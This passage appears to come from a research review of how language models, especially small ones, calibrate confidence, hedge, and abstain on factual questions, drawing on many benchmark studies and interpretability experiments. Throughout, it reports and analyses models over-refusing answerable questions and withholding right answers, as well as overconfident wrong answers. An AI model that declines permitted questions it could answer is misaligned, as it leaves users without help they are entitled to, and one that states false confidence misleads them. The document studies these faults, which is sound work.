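Raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high on SimpleQA increased accuracy a little but increased calibration error more. The models also became more confident in answers that were wrong at every setting. Calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, and by 2 points for Claude.

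*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) offers the strongest evidence that size affects how reasoning training changes confidence. It compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same size on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another set of factual questions. The small reasoning model was trained on reasoning text produced by DeepSeek-R1. The results cover only questions that every model in a given comparison attempted.

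| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.5% | 0.598 | 72% |
| 14B reasoning model | 10.5% | 0.692 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 66% |

If the models were overconfident in every bin, which is likely at such low accuracy, the last column is their mean stated confidence. On that assumption, the small reasoning model was about 8 points more confident than its counterpart and slightly less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 was about 11 points less confident than DeepSeek-V3 and more accurate, so its better calibration came partly from lower confidence.

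The small reasoning models also declined far fewer questions. When the 14B reasoning model answered questions that its counterpart, Qwen2.5 14B, had declined, 2.4% of its answers were right and its ECE was 0.718.

The models in these pairs differ in training as well as size. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while the small model learned from examples. When developers added reinforcement learning to the 14B reasoning model, its ECE on the shared questions fell only from 0.692 to 0.684. This suggests that the training method alone doesn't explain the gap, although the added training used coding problems rather than factual questions.

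### When frontier models underrate themselves

There are also reports of the most capable models being too cautious. In FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, a company blog post, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It calculated from primary turnout that about 1.34 million would. It then called the method unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

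The calculation was only just above the threshold, so it did not justify near-certainty, but a forecast of 25% contradicted it. FutureSearch found the example in a review of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Because the review selected for bad forecasts, it shows that the fault exists but not how common it is. The same review included an 85% forecast of an event that did not happen. These forecasts are also predictions about the future, not recalled facts.

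Rating one's overall ability is different from rating a single answer. Michael and colleagues give the example of a student who is certain she has failed an exam she passed. She underestimates her performance and is overconfident in that estimate. Asking "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" cannot separate the two errors.

The two kinds of rating should still agree. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i, the number it should expect to get right is

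expected score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A model that states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers should predict that about 90 are correct. If it predicts 60, then its confidence in the individual answers, its predicted total, or both must be wrong.

GPT-4o showed this inconsistency when Xu and colleagues gave it 100 SimpleQA questions. When it rated its answers one by one, its mean confidence was 87% and it got 31% right. When it answered ten at a time and then estimated its score, it estimated 78% and got 36%. When it estimated its score without answering first, it estimated 25%, while its accuracy in a separate run was again 36%. That 11-point gap is doubtful, because the paper also reports an ECE of 6 points, and ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Still, the estimate was more than 50 points lower when the model didn't answer first. A model's low prediction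 of its own score is therefore poor evidence that it will state low confidence in its answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than the others.

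## Do small models withhold or hedge answers they would have got right?

When a model replies "I don't know", it gives no confidence score to compare with its accuracy, so studies of stated confidence miss the answers it withholds. A high abstention rate doesn't prove underconfidence, since the withheld answers may be wrong.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked models for S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's small models, refused most questions about the less widely reported facts, but its accuracy on them was close to zero, so it withheld almost no right answers. It did not abstain in the same way when given an answer and asked whether it was correct.

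### Making the model guess

Zong and colleagues' two-stage test gets both the model's decision to answer or abstain and its forced guess from a single reply. The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know, and then to add its best guess. The researchers compared this prompt with one that only asks for an answer, using the 14,267 questions in PopQA. In the table, CAR is the share of right answers the model gives rather than withholds, ECR is the share of wrong answers it withholds, and J is 0 when abstention is unrelated to correctness.

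| Model | Answered, plain prompt | Answered, "I don't know" allowed | CAR | ECR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.006 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29.0% | 46.8% | 87.7% | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 0.306 |

The CAR, ECR and J columns are for the prompt that allows "I don't know". Llama answered only about 30 questions with that prompt, but got more than 4,000 right with the plain one, so it was withholding nearly all the answers it could get right.

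The guesses seem to be a fair measure of what the other two models can recall. GPT-5 mini's answers and guesses together were right on about 48% of the questions, compared with 45% for the plain prompt. Gemini's figures were 57% and 56%. Some of the correct guesses will have been lucky, since PopQA includes questions about people's occupations, and a guess of "politician" is sometimes right.

Per 1,000 questions, GPT-5 mini had about 483 right answers or guesses, of which it gave 226 and withheld 257. It also withheld about 453 wrong ones, so 36% of the answers it withheld were right. Gemini withheld far fewer right answers, about 93 per 1,000 questions, but gave many more wrong ones.

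### When is withholding a mistake?

These losses can still be worthwhile if wrong answers are harmful. Under SimpleQA's suggested scoring rule, with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, allowing "I don't know" raises the score per 100 questions from −6 to +16 for GPT-5 mini, from +11 to +25 for Gemini, and from −35 to about zero for Llama. Without the penalty, allowing it lowers all three models' scores, and Llama's falls almost to zero.

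GPT-5 mini's withheld guesses were right 36% of the time, so under this rule giving all of them would have scored an average of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 points per guess, which is worse than withholding them all. A low CAR therefore shows that a model withholds right answers, but not that it could have distinguished them from the wrong ones.

Llama's abstentions are harder to defend, because they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. They also depend on the prompt. The full I-CALM prompt, which adds a request for confidence, a statement of the rewards and a list of principles, raises Llama's coverage to 45%. The simpler prompt's layout may partly explain the abstentions. The prompt tells the model in advance that it can guess after "I don't know", and it includes a template with a space for that guess. An 8B model might fill in the whole template whether or not it is unsure.

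How many right answers a model loses by abstaining also depends on the questions. Llama answered none of the SimpleQA Verified questions when the prompt allowed "I don't know". It had got only about 5% right with the plain prompt, so it lost about 5 right answers per 100 questions, compared with about 30 on PopQA. GPT-5 mini answered 15.7% of SimpleQA Verified and kept 24.3% of its right answers, while Gemini answered 61.8% and kept 74.7%.

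None of these results isolates the effect of size. The table contains no large model, the sizes of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are undisclosed, and the three models come from different companies. GPT-5 mini also ran with minimal reasoning effort.

The paper's appendix gives GPT-5 mini the identifier "gpt-5.5", which leaves some doubt about which OpenAI model the researchers used. The identifier is probably a slip, because the model got only 13% of SimpleQA Verified right with the plain prompt. That is close to GPT-5 mini's closed-book score on the FACTS Leaderboard and far below the full GPT-5's.

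### Asking again without the option to abstain

Researchers can avoid the problem of an announced guess by asking the question again in a separate run. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with true/false logic questions in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, the latest version of which covers GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions on average, although every question had a definite answer. When they removed the option and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right.

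A coin would get 50%, so the result needs a correction for luck. If a model knows a share α of the answers it withheld and guesses at random on the rest, then

P(right) = α + (1 − α) / 2

α = 2 × P(right) − 1 = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

By this estimate, the models knew on average roughly a third of the answers they withheld, but the share varied widely between cases. On the harder of the two question sets, GPT-5.4 Nano chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time, the highest rate in the study. When it had to choose true or false, it got only 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so this case gave the least evidence of withheld knowledge.

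The study also compares sizes within one family, Google's Gemma 4. The instruction-tuned versions of the two smallest models chose "Unknown" more often than the versions without that training. The difference nearly disappeared in the two largest models, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters. This is better evidence that size matters than a comparison across companies, but the questions tested logic rather than recall.

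The effect almost vanished on multiple-choice tests that involve more recall. When "Unknown" was added as an option, the three main models abstained on at most 2.5% of questions in ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and their accuracy fell by no more than 2.9 percentage points. Because a small model's abstention rate can vary this much between types of question, a test with four options is a poor guide to how often it will reply "I don't know" to an open question.

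*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses a similar design to estimate the answering threshold. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with an option to abstain. The researchers fitted a curve relating each model's confidence to its abstentions, and took the threshold to be the confidence at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Unlike the two-stage test, this method helps distinguish low confidence from a high threshold.

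The threshold also depends on the instructions. This study's prompt told models to "be very careful" and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model that follows such a warning will abstain more often even if its confidence in the answers has not changed.

### Refusal rates across more models

Several larger comparisons report how often models decline to answer, but do not make them guess afterwards. On SimpleQA, Chhikara recorded a "not attempted" rate that includes vague and evasive replies as well as outright refusals. The rate was 19% for Llama 3.1 8B, 21% for Llama 3 8B and 33% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 6% to 8% for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

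The small open-weight models declined more often, but they probably withheld few right answers by doing so. Gemma 2 9B was right on about 8% of the questions it attempted. If it would have been right equally often on the questions it declined, it withheld fewer than 3 right answers per 100 questions. The OpenAI results don't show a simple effect of size, since the cheap GPT-4o mini declined slightly less often than GPT-4o (6.8% and 7.9%).

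Chhikara also gave the models four possible answers to choose from. "Not attempted" replies then fell below 2% for every model, and the three small open-weight models got 44 to 46% right, above the 25% expected from guessing. They could recognize some answers that they had not produced unaided. But recognizing a name in a list is easier than recalling it, so this does not mean they had been withholding those answers.

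Refusal rates also vary with the prompt and the grading. GPT-4o mini left fewer than 1% of questions unanswered in the original SimpleQA results, but 6.8% in Chhikara's test. In newer results from Zong and colleagues on SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question with the plain prompt, and Llama 3 8B answered 99.6%. Chhikara's grader had marked 21% of Llama 3 8B's replies to the original SimpleQA questions as "not attempted".

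*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that excessive refusal is not limited to small models. The researchers used a language model to write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages. Because most models train on Wikipedia, the researchers treated every question as answerable and counted every refusal as false. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Right, out of all questions |
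|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 76% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% |

Model family affected refusal rates more than size did. Among the four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, refusal rates ranged from 8% to 83%. Llama 3.1 405B refused more than half of the questions, far more than Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B or Mistral 7B. Within families, the larger model usually refused somewhat less, but Qwen2.5 14B refused slightly more than the 7B model (16% compared with 14%).

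A "false refusal" can be on a question the model would have got wrong, because training on Wikipedia doesn't guarantee that it can recall every detail. The other three open-weight models of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B answered most questions and got 13 to 19% of the whole set right. If Llama could recall about as much, answering instead of refusing would have given it 4 to 10 more right answers per 100 questions, and the great majority of the 83 answers it withheld would have been wrong.

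Comparing the two 70B models gives a better estimate, for a larger model, of how often a refusal replaces a right answer. Llama 3.3 70B refused 32 fewer questions per 100 than Llama 3.1 70B, and gave about 10 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. If the two versions know roughly the same facts, the older one would have been right on about three in ten of the extra questions it refused. The models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference in refusals.

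Llama and Claude models refused more often when the question came from an obscure page. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 83% to 23% when the questions asked for longer answers and covered only better-known pages. That drop could come from the better-known subjects, the longer format or both.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) looks at the opposite problem, whether models abstain when a question can't be answered properly, for instance because of a false assumption. Among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average performance, so a larger model may know more facts without being better at deciding when to abstain.

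### Do hedging words track correctness?

A model can also give a right answer but make it sound doubtful. Such hedging was uncommon in early chat models unless the prompt asked for it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested nine models, including Llama 2 7B and 13B, and found that they mostly answered without saying how confident they were. When they did, they overused words of certainty.

To find out whether hedges are informative, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, asked seven models to include a phrase such as "fairly certain" with each answer. They then calculated how often the answers with each phrase were right:

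accuracy of a phrase = right answers with the phrase / all answers with the phrase

If a model's answers with "I think" are right 85% of the time, a user could learn to read the phrase as an 85% chance of being right, whether or not the model uses it as a person would. The researchers measured how often answers with each phrase were right on one group of questions, then used that rate to predict accuracy on another group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was 10 percentage points when both groups came from the same question set and 16 when they came from different sets. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, the error was 23 points.

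The other two small models were less consistent. Within a question set, phrases gave errors of 8 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 11 for Mistral 7B. Across sets, the errors rose to 24 and 25, slightly higher than for stated percentages. A hedge is therefore most useful to someone who has already checked what it means for that model on similar questions.

Low error does not show that the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that wrote "I think" beside every answer would have almost no error within a question set, because the phrase would predict the model's average accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's common phrases came fairly close to this. Among phrases it used at least 50 times, the typical spread in accuracy was only 11% of the average, or about 7 percentage points for a model that is right 60% of the time.

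A phrase that went with the most accurate answers on one question set could also rank much lower on another. On a scale where 1 means the phrases ranked in the same order on every set and 0 means the orders were unrelated, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.10 and 0.12. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B scored 0.35 and 0.37, and GPT-4o scored 0.28. The larger models' advantage was less clear when rarer phrases were excluded, because Mistral's score rose to 0.31, though Llama's fell just below zero.

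Liu and colleagues also treat it as a failure that only 4 of their 49 combinations of model and question set included a phrase whose accompanying answers were right less than 10% of the time. This result doesn't show that the models' hedges were too cautious, because six of the seven question sets used yes/no or multiple-choice questions, on which even a random guess is right more than 10% of the time.

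*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) found a stronger pattern in whether a model hedges at all. The study tested 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, then compared each phrase with the model's consistency, which they measured by asking the same question several times and checking for contradictions.

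Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order across question sets, but often because unhedged answers were consistently near the top. Without unhedged answers, the ranking score fell from 0.46 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.79 to 0.47 for Qwen3 4B, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the larger Qwen3 32B, but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3 1.7B. So in many models, whether an answer is hedged is more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "I think". Wrong answers also tended to come with the phrases that models used when they were less consistent, so hedging had some connection to correctness.

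Some hedges may also be too cautious. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, Liu and Cohan measured the gap between how decisive each phrase sounds to people and how consistent the model's answers were. The gap tended to be larger for phrases that accompanied more consistent answers. If a model's consistency is 0.9 and the gap is greater than 0.1, the phrase must understate that consistency, because decisiveness can't exceed 1. But a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time, so a hedge that understates consistency may still be appropriate.

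The evidence that small models hedge too much on right answers is weaker than the evidence that some abstain too much. The literature review in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026) still describes hedging phrases as unreliable signs of a model's certainty. A user who discards every hedged answer will probably remove some errors but will also lose right answers, and how many depends on the model and the questions.

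## Why would a model hold back an answer it has?

A model can withhold a right answer for two reasons. Its internal signal of knowing may be weak, so that it struggles to tell answers it would get right from answers it would get wrong. Or the signal may be good but the threshold for answering too high, so that the model gives only the few answers it is surest of. The difference matters because a prompt can easily move the threshold but may do nothing to improve a weak signal.

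### What each cause predicts

Suppose each candidate answer has an internal score, and that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers average 0, right answers average d, and the model answers when the score is above a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

CAR = 1 − Φ(t − d)

ECR = Φ(t)

J = Φ(t) − Φ(t − d)

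| Signal | Threshold | CAR | ECR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (d = 2) | 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Strong (d = 2) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Weak (d = 0.2) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Weak (d = 0.2) | −1 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

When the signal is strong, lowering the threshold from 4 to 1 restores most of the withheld right answers and only 16% of the wrong ones. With a weak signal, it restores both at almost the same rate.

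The first row also shows why researchers can't identify the cause from a single prompt. J cannot exceed CAR, so a model that withholds nearly everything, as Llama 3 8B did on PopQA, will have a J near zero however good its signal is. Researchers have to vary the prompt and see which withheld answers the model then gives.

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used four system prompts to make models more or less cautious on SimpleQA questions, then asked the refused questions again without the option to refuse. From the results they estimated a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means refusals are unrelated to errors. The estimate relies on a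 statistical assumption about how the two probabilities vary together, because one reply per question doesn't reveal either probability.

In a comparison of five models, refusal rates differed by 98% on average between the most and least cautious prompts, on the paper's normalized scale, while the index differed by 7%. The index figure is small partly because rises and falls cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the index changed by about 18%, still far less than the refusal rate. In general, the prompts moved the threshold much more than they changed the signal.

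Gemma 3 12B, the only small model of the five, had the largest changes in both refusals and the index, which changed by 42%. So it is less safe to assume that a new prompt won't affect how well a small model's refusals target its errors. Across all 16 models that Pan and colleagues tested, model family predicted the index better than size did.

### Recognizing a name

Some of the signal seems to come from whether the model recognizes the subject of the question. In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company's small tier. They broke its internal activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to one recognizable thing, and traced which features influenced the first word of a reply.

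One group of features pushes the model to say it can't answer. Features that respond to any question in a chat switch this group on, so declining seems to be the default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognize the name and declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Without the chat format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball". Its later training as an assistant presumably added the habit of declining.

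The researchers then changed the features directly. Boosting the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Inhibiting them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the right sport. But boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

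In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the Gemma models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones.

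In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, boosting the main "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate on questions about unknown entities to almost 100%. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting the feature also made the 2B model decline a question about a well-known player.

The "unknown" feature affects recall as well as refusal. To answer a question about a person, later parts of the model attend to the name and extract the relevant fact from it. Ferrando and colleagues found that boosting the feature reduced this attention, even when the name was a known one. A failure of recognition might therefore make a fact harder to retrieve. If so, a prompt that forced the model to guess would not recover some of the withheld answers.

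Together, the two studies suggest how a model could reply "I don't know" about a fact it has stored. The model declines to answer by default, and a name that is rare or written in an unusual form may activate the recognition features too weakly to suppress that default. The model then starts its reply with an apology, even though a forced guess might have been right.

The researchers produced this failure by altering a model's internal activity. The idea that it also explains why unaltered models withhold answers is an inference. Testing it would require collecting questions that a model declined but got right when forced to guess, then checking whether recognition was weak on those questions in particular. Neither study reports such a test. The refusal rates that Bang and colleagues measured do fit the explanation, since Llama and Claude models refused more often when a question came from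 an obscure page.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer when it should decline, because it recognizes a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

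Small models have some internal information about their own errors. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In Shen's tests, the stated confidence of models below 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of about 0.5 (chance level), though on different questions. The Gemma result covers only questions the model attempted, and excludes questions about basketball players because the model refused almost all of them.

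### Does confidence drive abstention?

A feature that predicts errors helps only if the model uses it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether models do, using SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. In the first two phases, models answer first without the option to abstain, then with it. In the third, the researchers alter a model's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence and count how often it abstains. In the fourth, they instruct models to abstain when their confidence is below a threshold, which they vary from 0 to 100%.

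In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Confidence from the first phase, based on token probabilities and rescaled to match accuracy, predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did. For a question of average difficulty, the fitted curve is roughly

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − 77) / 20))

where C is confidence in percent. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77%. The 20 in the formula makes the change gradual, so the model would still abstain 27% of the time at a confidence of 97%, and answer 27% of the time at 57%.

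Because this change is gradual, the model withholds many right answers and gives many wrong ones. If GPT-4o's first-phase answers count as its candidates, it kept about 47% of its right answers and withheld about 63% of its wrong ones, for a J of 0.10. These figures are approximate, because its preferred answer changed on about 18% of the questions once it could abstain. Its token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. A model can therefore have a good signal and abstain badly, because its decisions follow the signal only loosely. The result also shows that a large model can withhold many right answers when a prompt urges it to be careful, as this one did.

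For the third phase, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They measured how this activity differed between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity, or subtracting it, moved the abstention rate from 28.2% to as low as 7.0% or as high as 66.5%.

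| | Pushed toward low confidence | Pushed toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| Right, of those answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right, of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |

The last row follows from the other two. Pushing the model from low to high confidence added about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. About half of the extra answers were therefore right, not much below the 59% accuracy of the model's answers when it was most cautious. The weak-signal rows of the invented example show the same pattern, and Gemma's token probabilities were also a weak signal, with an AUROC of only 0.62.

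The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This split calls for some caution because they measured confidence partly by the probability the model gave to the abstain option, which is very close to measuring abstention itself. The experiment clearly shows that something inside the model controls how readily it answers, but this may be a tendency to choose "abstain" rather than confidence in the answer.

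The fourth phase showed that GPT-4o is more cautious than its instructions require. When the prompt set the confidence threshold at 46%, the model still abstained half the time at 80% confidence.

In all four models the study analyzed, stated confidence and token probability each predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for the other. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at predicting whether an answer was right. A model may therefore abstain partly because of a self-assessment that is less accurate than its token probabilities. This part of the evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change stated confidence separately.

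The smallest of the four models has 27 billion parameters, so none of them is small. Abstention rates in the second phase ranged from 27% to 82%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time, too rarely to analyze.

### When small models notice a problem but answer anyway

Evidence from smaller models suggests a different fault, in which the model detects a problem with the question but does not act on it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave models mathematics and programming questions with no valid answer, such as one that requires dividing by zero. In eleven models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the model's internal activity separated these questions from answerable ones before the reply began, with an average AUROC of 0.94. For the smallest model, SmolLM2 1.7B, the AUROC was 0.88 on the mathematics questions. Yet the models often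 answered anyway and almost never plainly refused.

Strengthening this direction made models more likely to point out that a question had no answer, and reversing it made them less likely to. The models could therefore use this information, but normally did not use it enough. The study tested impossible calculations, which differ from forgotten facts, so it doesn't show that small models can also detect which facts they have forgotten.

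Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared hedging, abstention and confidence scores in one small model, Qwen3 4B. They used 450 short stories about hidden objects. In some, the clues show where the object is, while in others two places remain possible and the model should express doubt. In the ambiguous stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5.

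The model's internal activity suggests that it is certain by default, and that a small set of features overrides this when there is reason for doubt. Boosting 20 of these features turned 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers into "I don't know", but changed only 1 of 241 scores. The model was already giving the top score a probability of about 95%, so the features had little room to affect it.

This may explain how a small model can state very high confidence yet abstain often. The same internal doubt can be strong enough to produce "I don't know" but too weak to change the confidence score the model almost always writes. However, Qwen3 4B did not over-abstain in this test. It consistently expressed certainty when the clues determined the answer.

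Its default is also the opposite of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is to decline unless it recognizes the subject. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since the stories contain all the necessary facts, but we can't assume that all small models start from the same default.

### How training teaches refusal

If a model declines to answer by default, it probably learned to do so in training. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, is unlikely to write "I don't know". Developers add that behavior later by training the model on example replies.

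*R-Tuning* (2023) finds questions that a model answers wrongly, then trains the model to express uncertainty on them and to answer the rest. The paper reports that the ability to refuse, which it calls a "meta-skill", carries over to new tasks. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used the method in its experiments because it was so widely adopted.

But a model that applies its refusal training to new tasks can also refuse questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found substantial over-refusal after this kind of training and gives two reasons for it. First, questions that the model represents similarly can have opposite target replies, one a fact and the other "I don't know", which makes it harder for the model to learn which to answer. Second, the model may learn an answer during training that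 it got wrong at the start, while the target reply for that question remains "I don't know".

*R-Tuning* also checks each question only once. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing that check. If it fails, training teaches it to decline a question it can usually answer.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured false refusals after a more careful procedure called Recall Rewrite. They split example replies into separate claims and asked the base version of Qwen3 4B several questions about each one. They removed the claims the model could not recall consistently, and replaced the reply with a refusal if too little remained. The table compares a model trained on the edited replies with one trained on the originals. Half the questions in each set are unanswerable, for instance because they mention something that doesn't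 exist. The false-refusal rates are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Question set | Correct refusals, ordinary training | Correct refusals, Recall Rewrite | False refusals, ordinary training | False refusals, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled false refusals on all three sets. The difference between correct and false refusals, which works like J, rose slightly on NEC and RefuNQ and fell slightly on FalseQA. So the training mostly made the model more likely to refuse, and only slightly better at choosing when to refuse. Some of these false refusals replaced wrong answers, as in Bang and colleagues' figures.

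The Recall Rewrite model declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the declined prompts asked for creative writing, where no fact was missing, so the model seems to have learned refusal partly as a style of reply.

Another experiment in the same study shows that copying a style can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues trained three versions of the model, each on 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary replies, and changed only how many of the factual claims in the ordinary replies the base model already knew. They then asked each version for biographies of 500 people. The version trained on claims the base model didn't know declined 4 of the requests. The version for which it knew half the claims declined 13, and the version for which it knew all of them declined 214. If the model had only been copying a style, the same 302 refusals should have had a similar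 effect each time. They had a large effect only when the base model knew all the claims, perhaps because only then did the examples show a consistent difference between knowing and not knowing. The result comes from one base model and one set of examples.

Safety training may also contribute. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how models' internal activity shifts when they refuse harmful requests and when they refuse requests about things that don't exist. They studied Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means the two shifts have the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. Adding either shift to a model's activity generally raised refusals of harmless, answerable requests, most of all in Llama.

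Du and Hu found almost no overlap (0.09) between the direction for impossible questions and the one for refusing harmful requests. The apparent conflict with Son and colleagues may arise because Son and colleagues kept only requests that every model refused, while Du and Hu studied questions that models usually tried to answer. The two kinds of refusal may share a final step that often isn't triggered when a model detects an impossible question.

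If the two kinds of refusal share a step, training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it more likely to decline harmless factual questions. In the study, models gave substantially fewer right answers to factual questions when safety training came before training to admit ignorance. The reverse order largely avoided this loss. The researchers did not test whether safety training in commercial models makes them decline ordinary factual questions too often.

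### Does a small model take permission as an order?

A model that follows instructions but is not very sensitive to their conditions might treat permission to abstain as a request to do so. Given a prompt that includes "you may answer 'I don't know'", it would then abstain whatever its confidence. That would be a third cause, separate from a weak signal and a high threshold.

Refusal sometimes depends more on the prompt's instructions than on the question. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had apparently learned to refuse when told to, rather than whenever it lacked an answer.

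Wording alone can also greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the instruction that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the confidence threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%. In Ling and colleagues' Gemma 4 comparison, instruction tuning raised abstention mainly in the smallest models, which hints that small models react more strongly.

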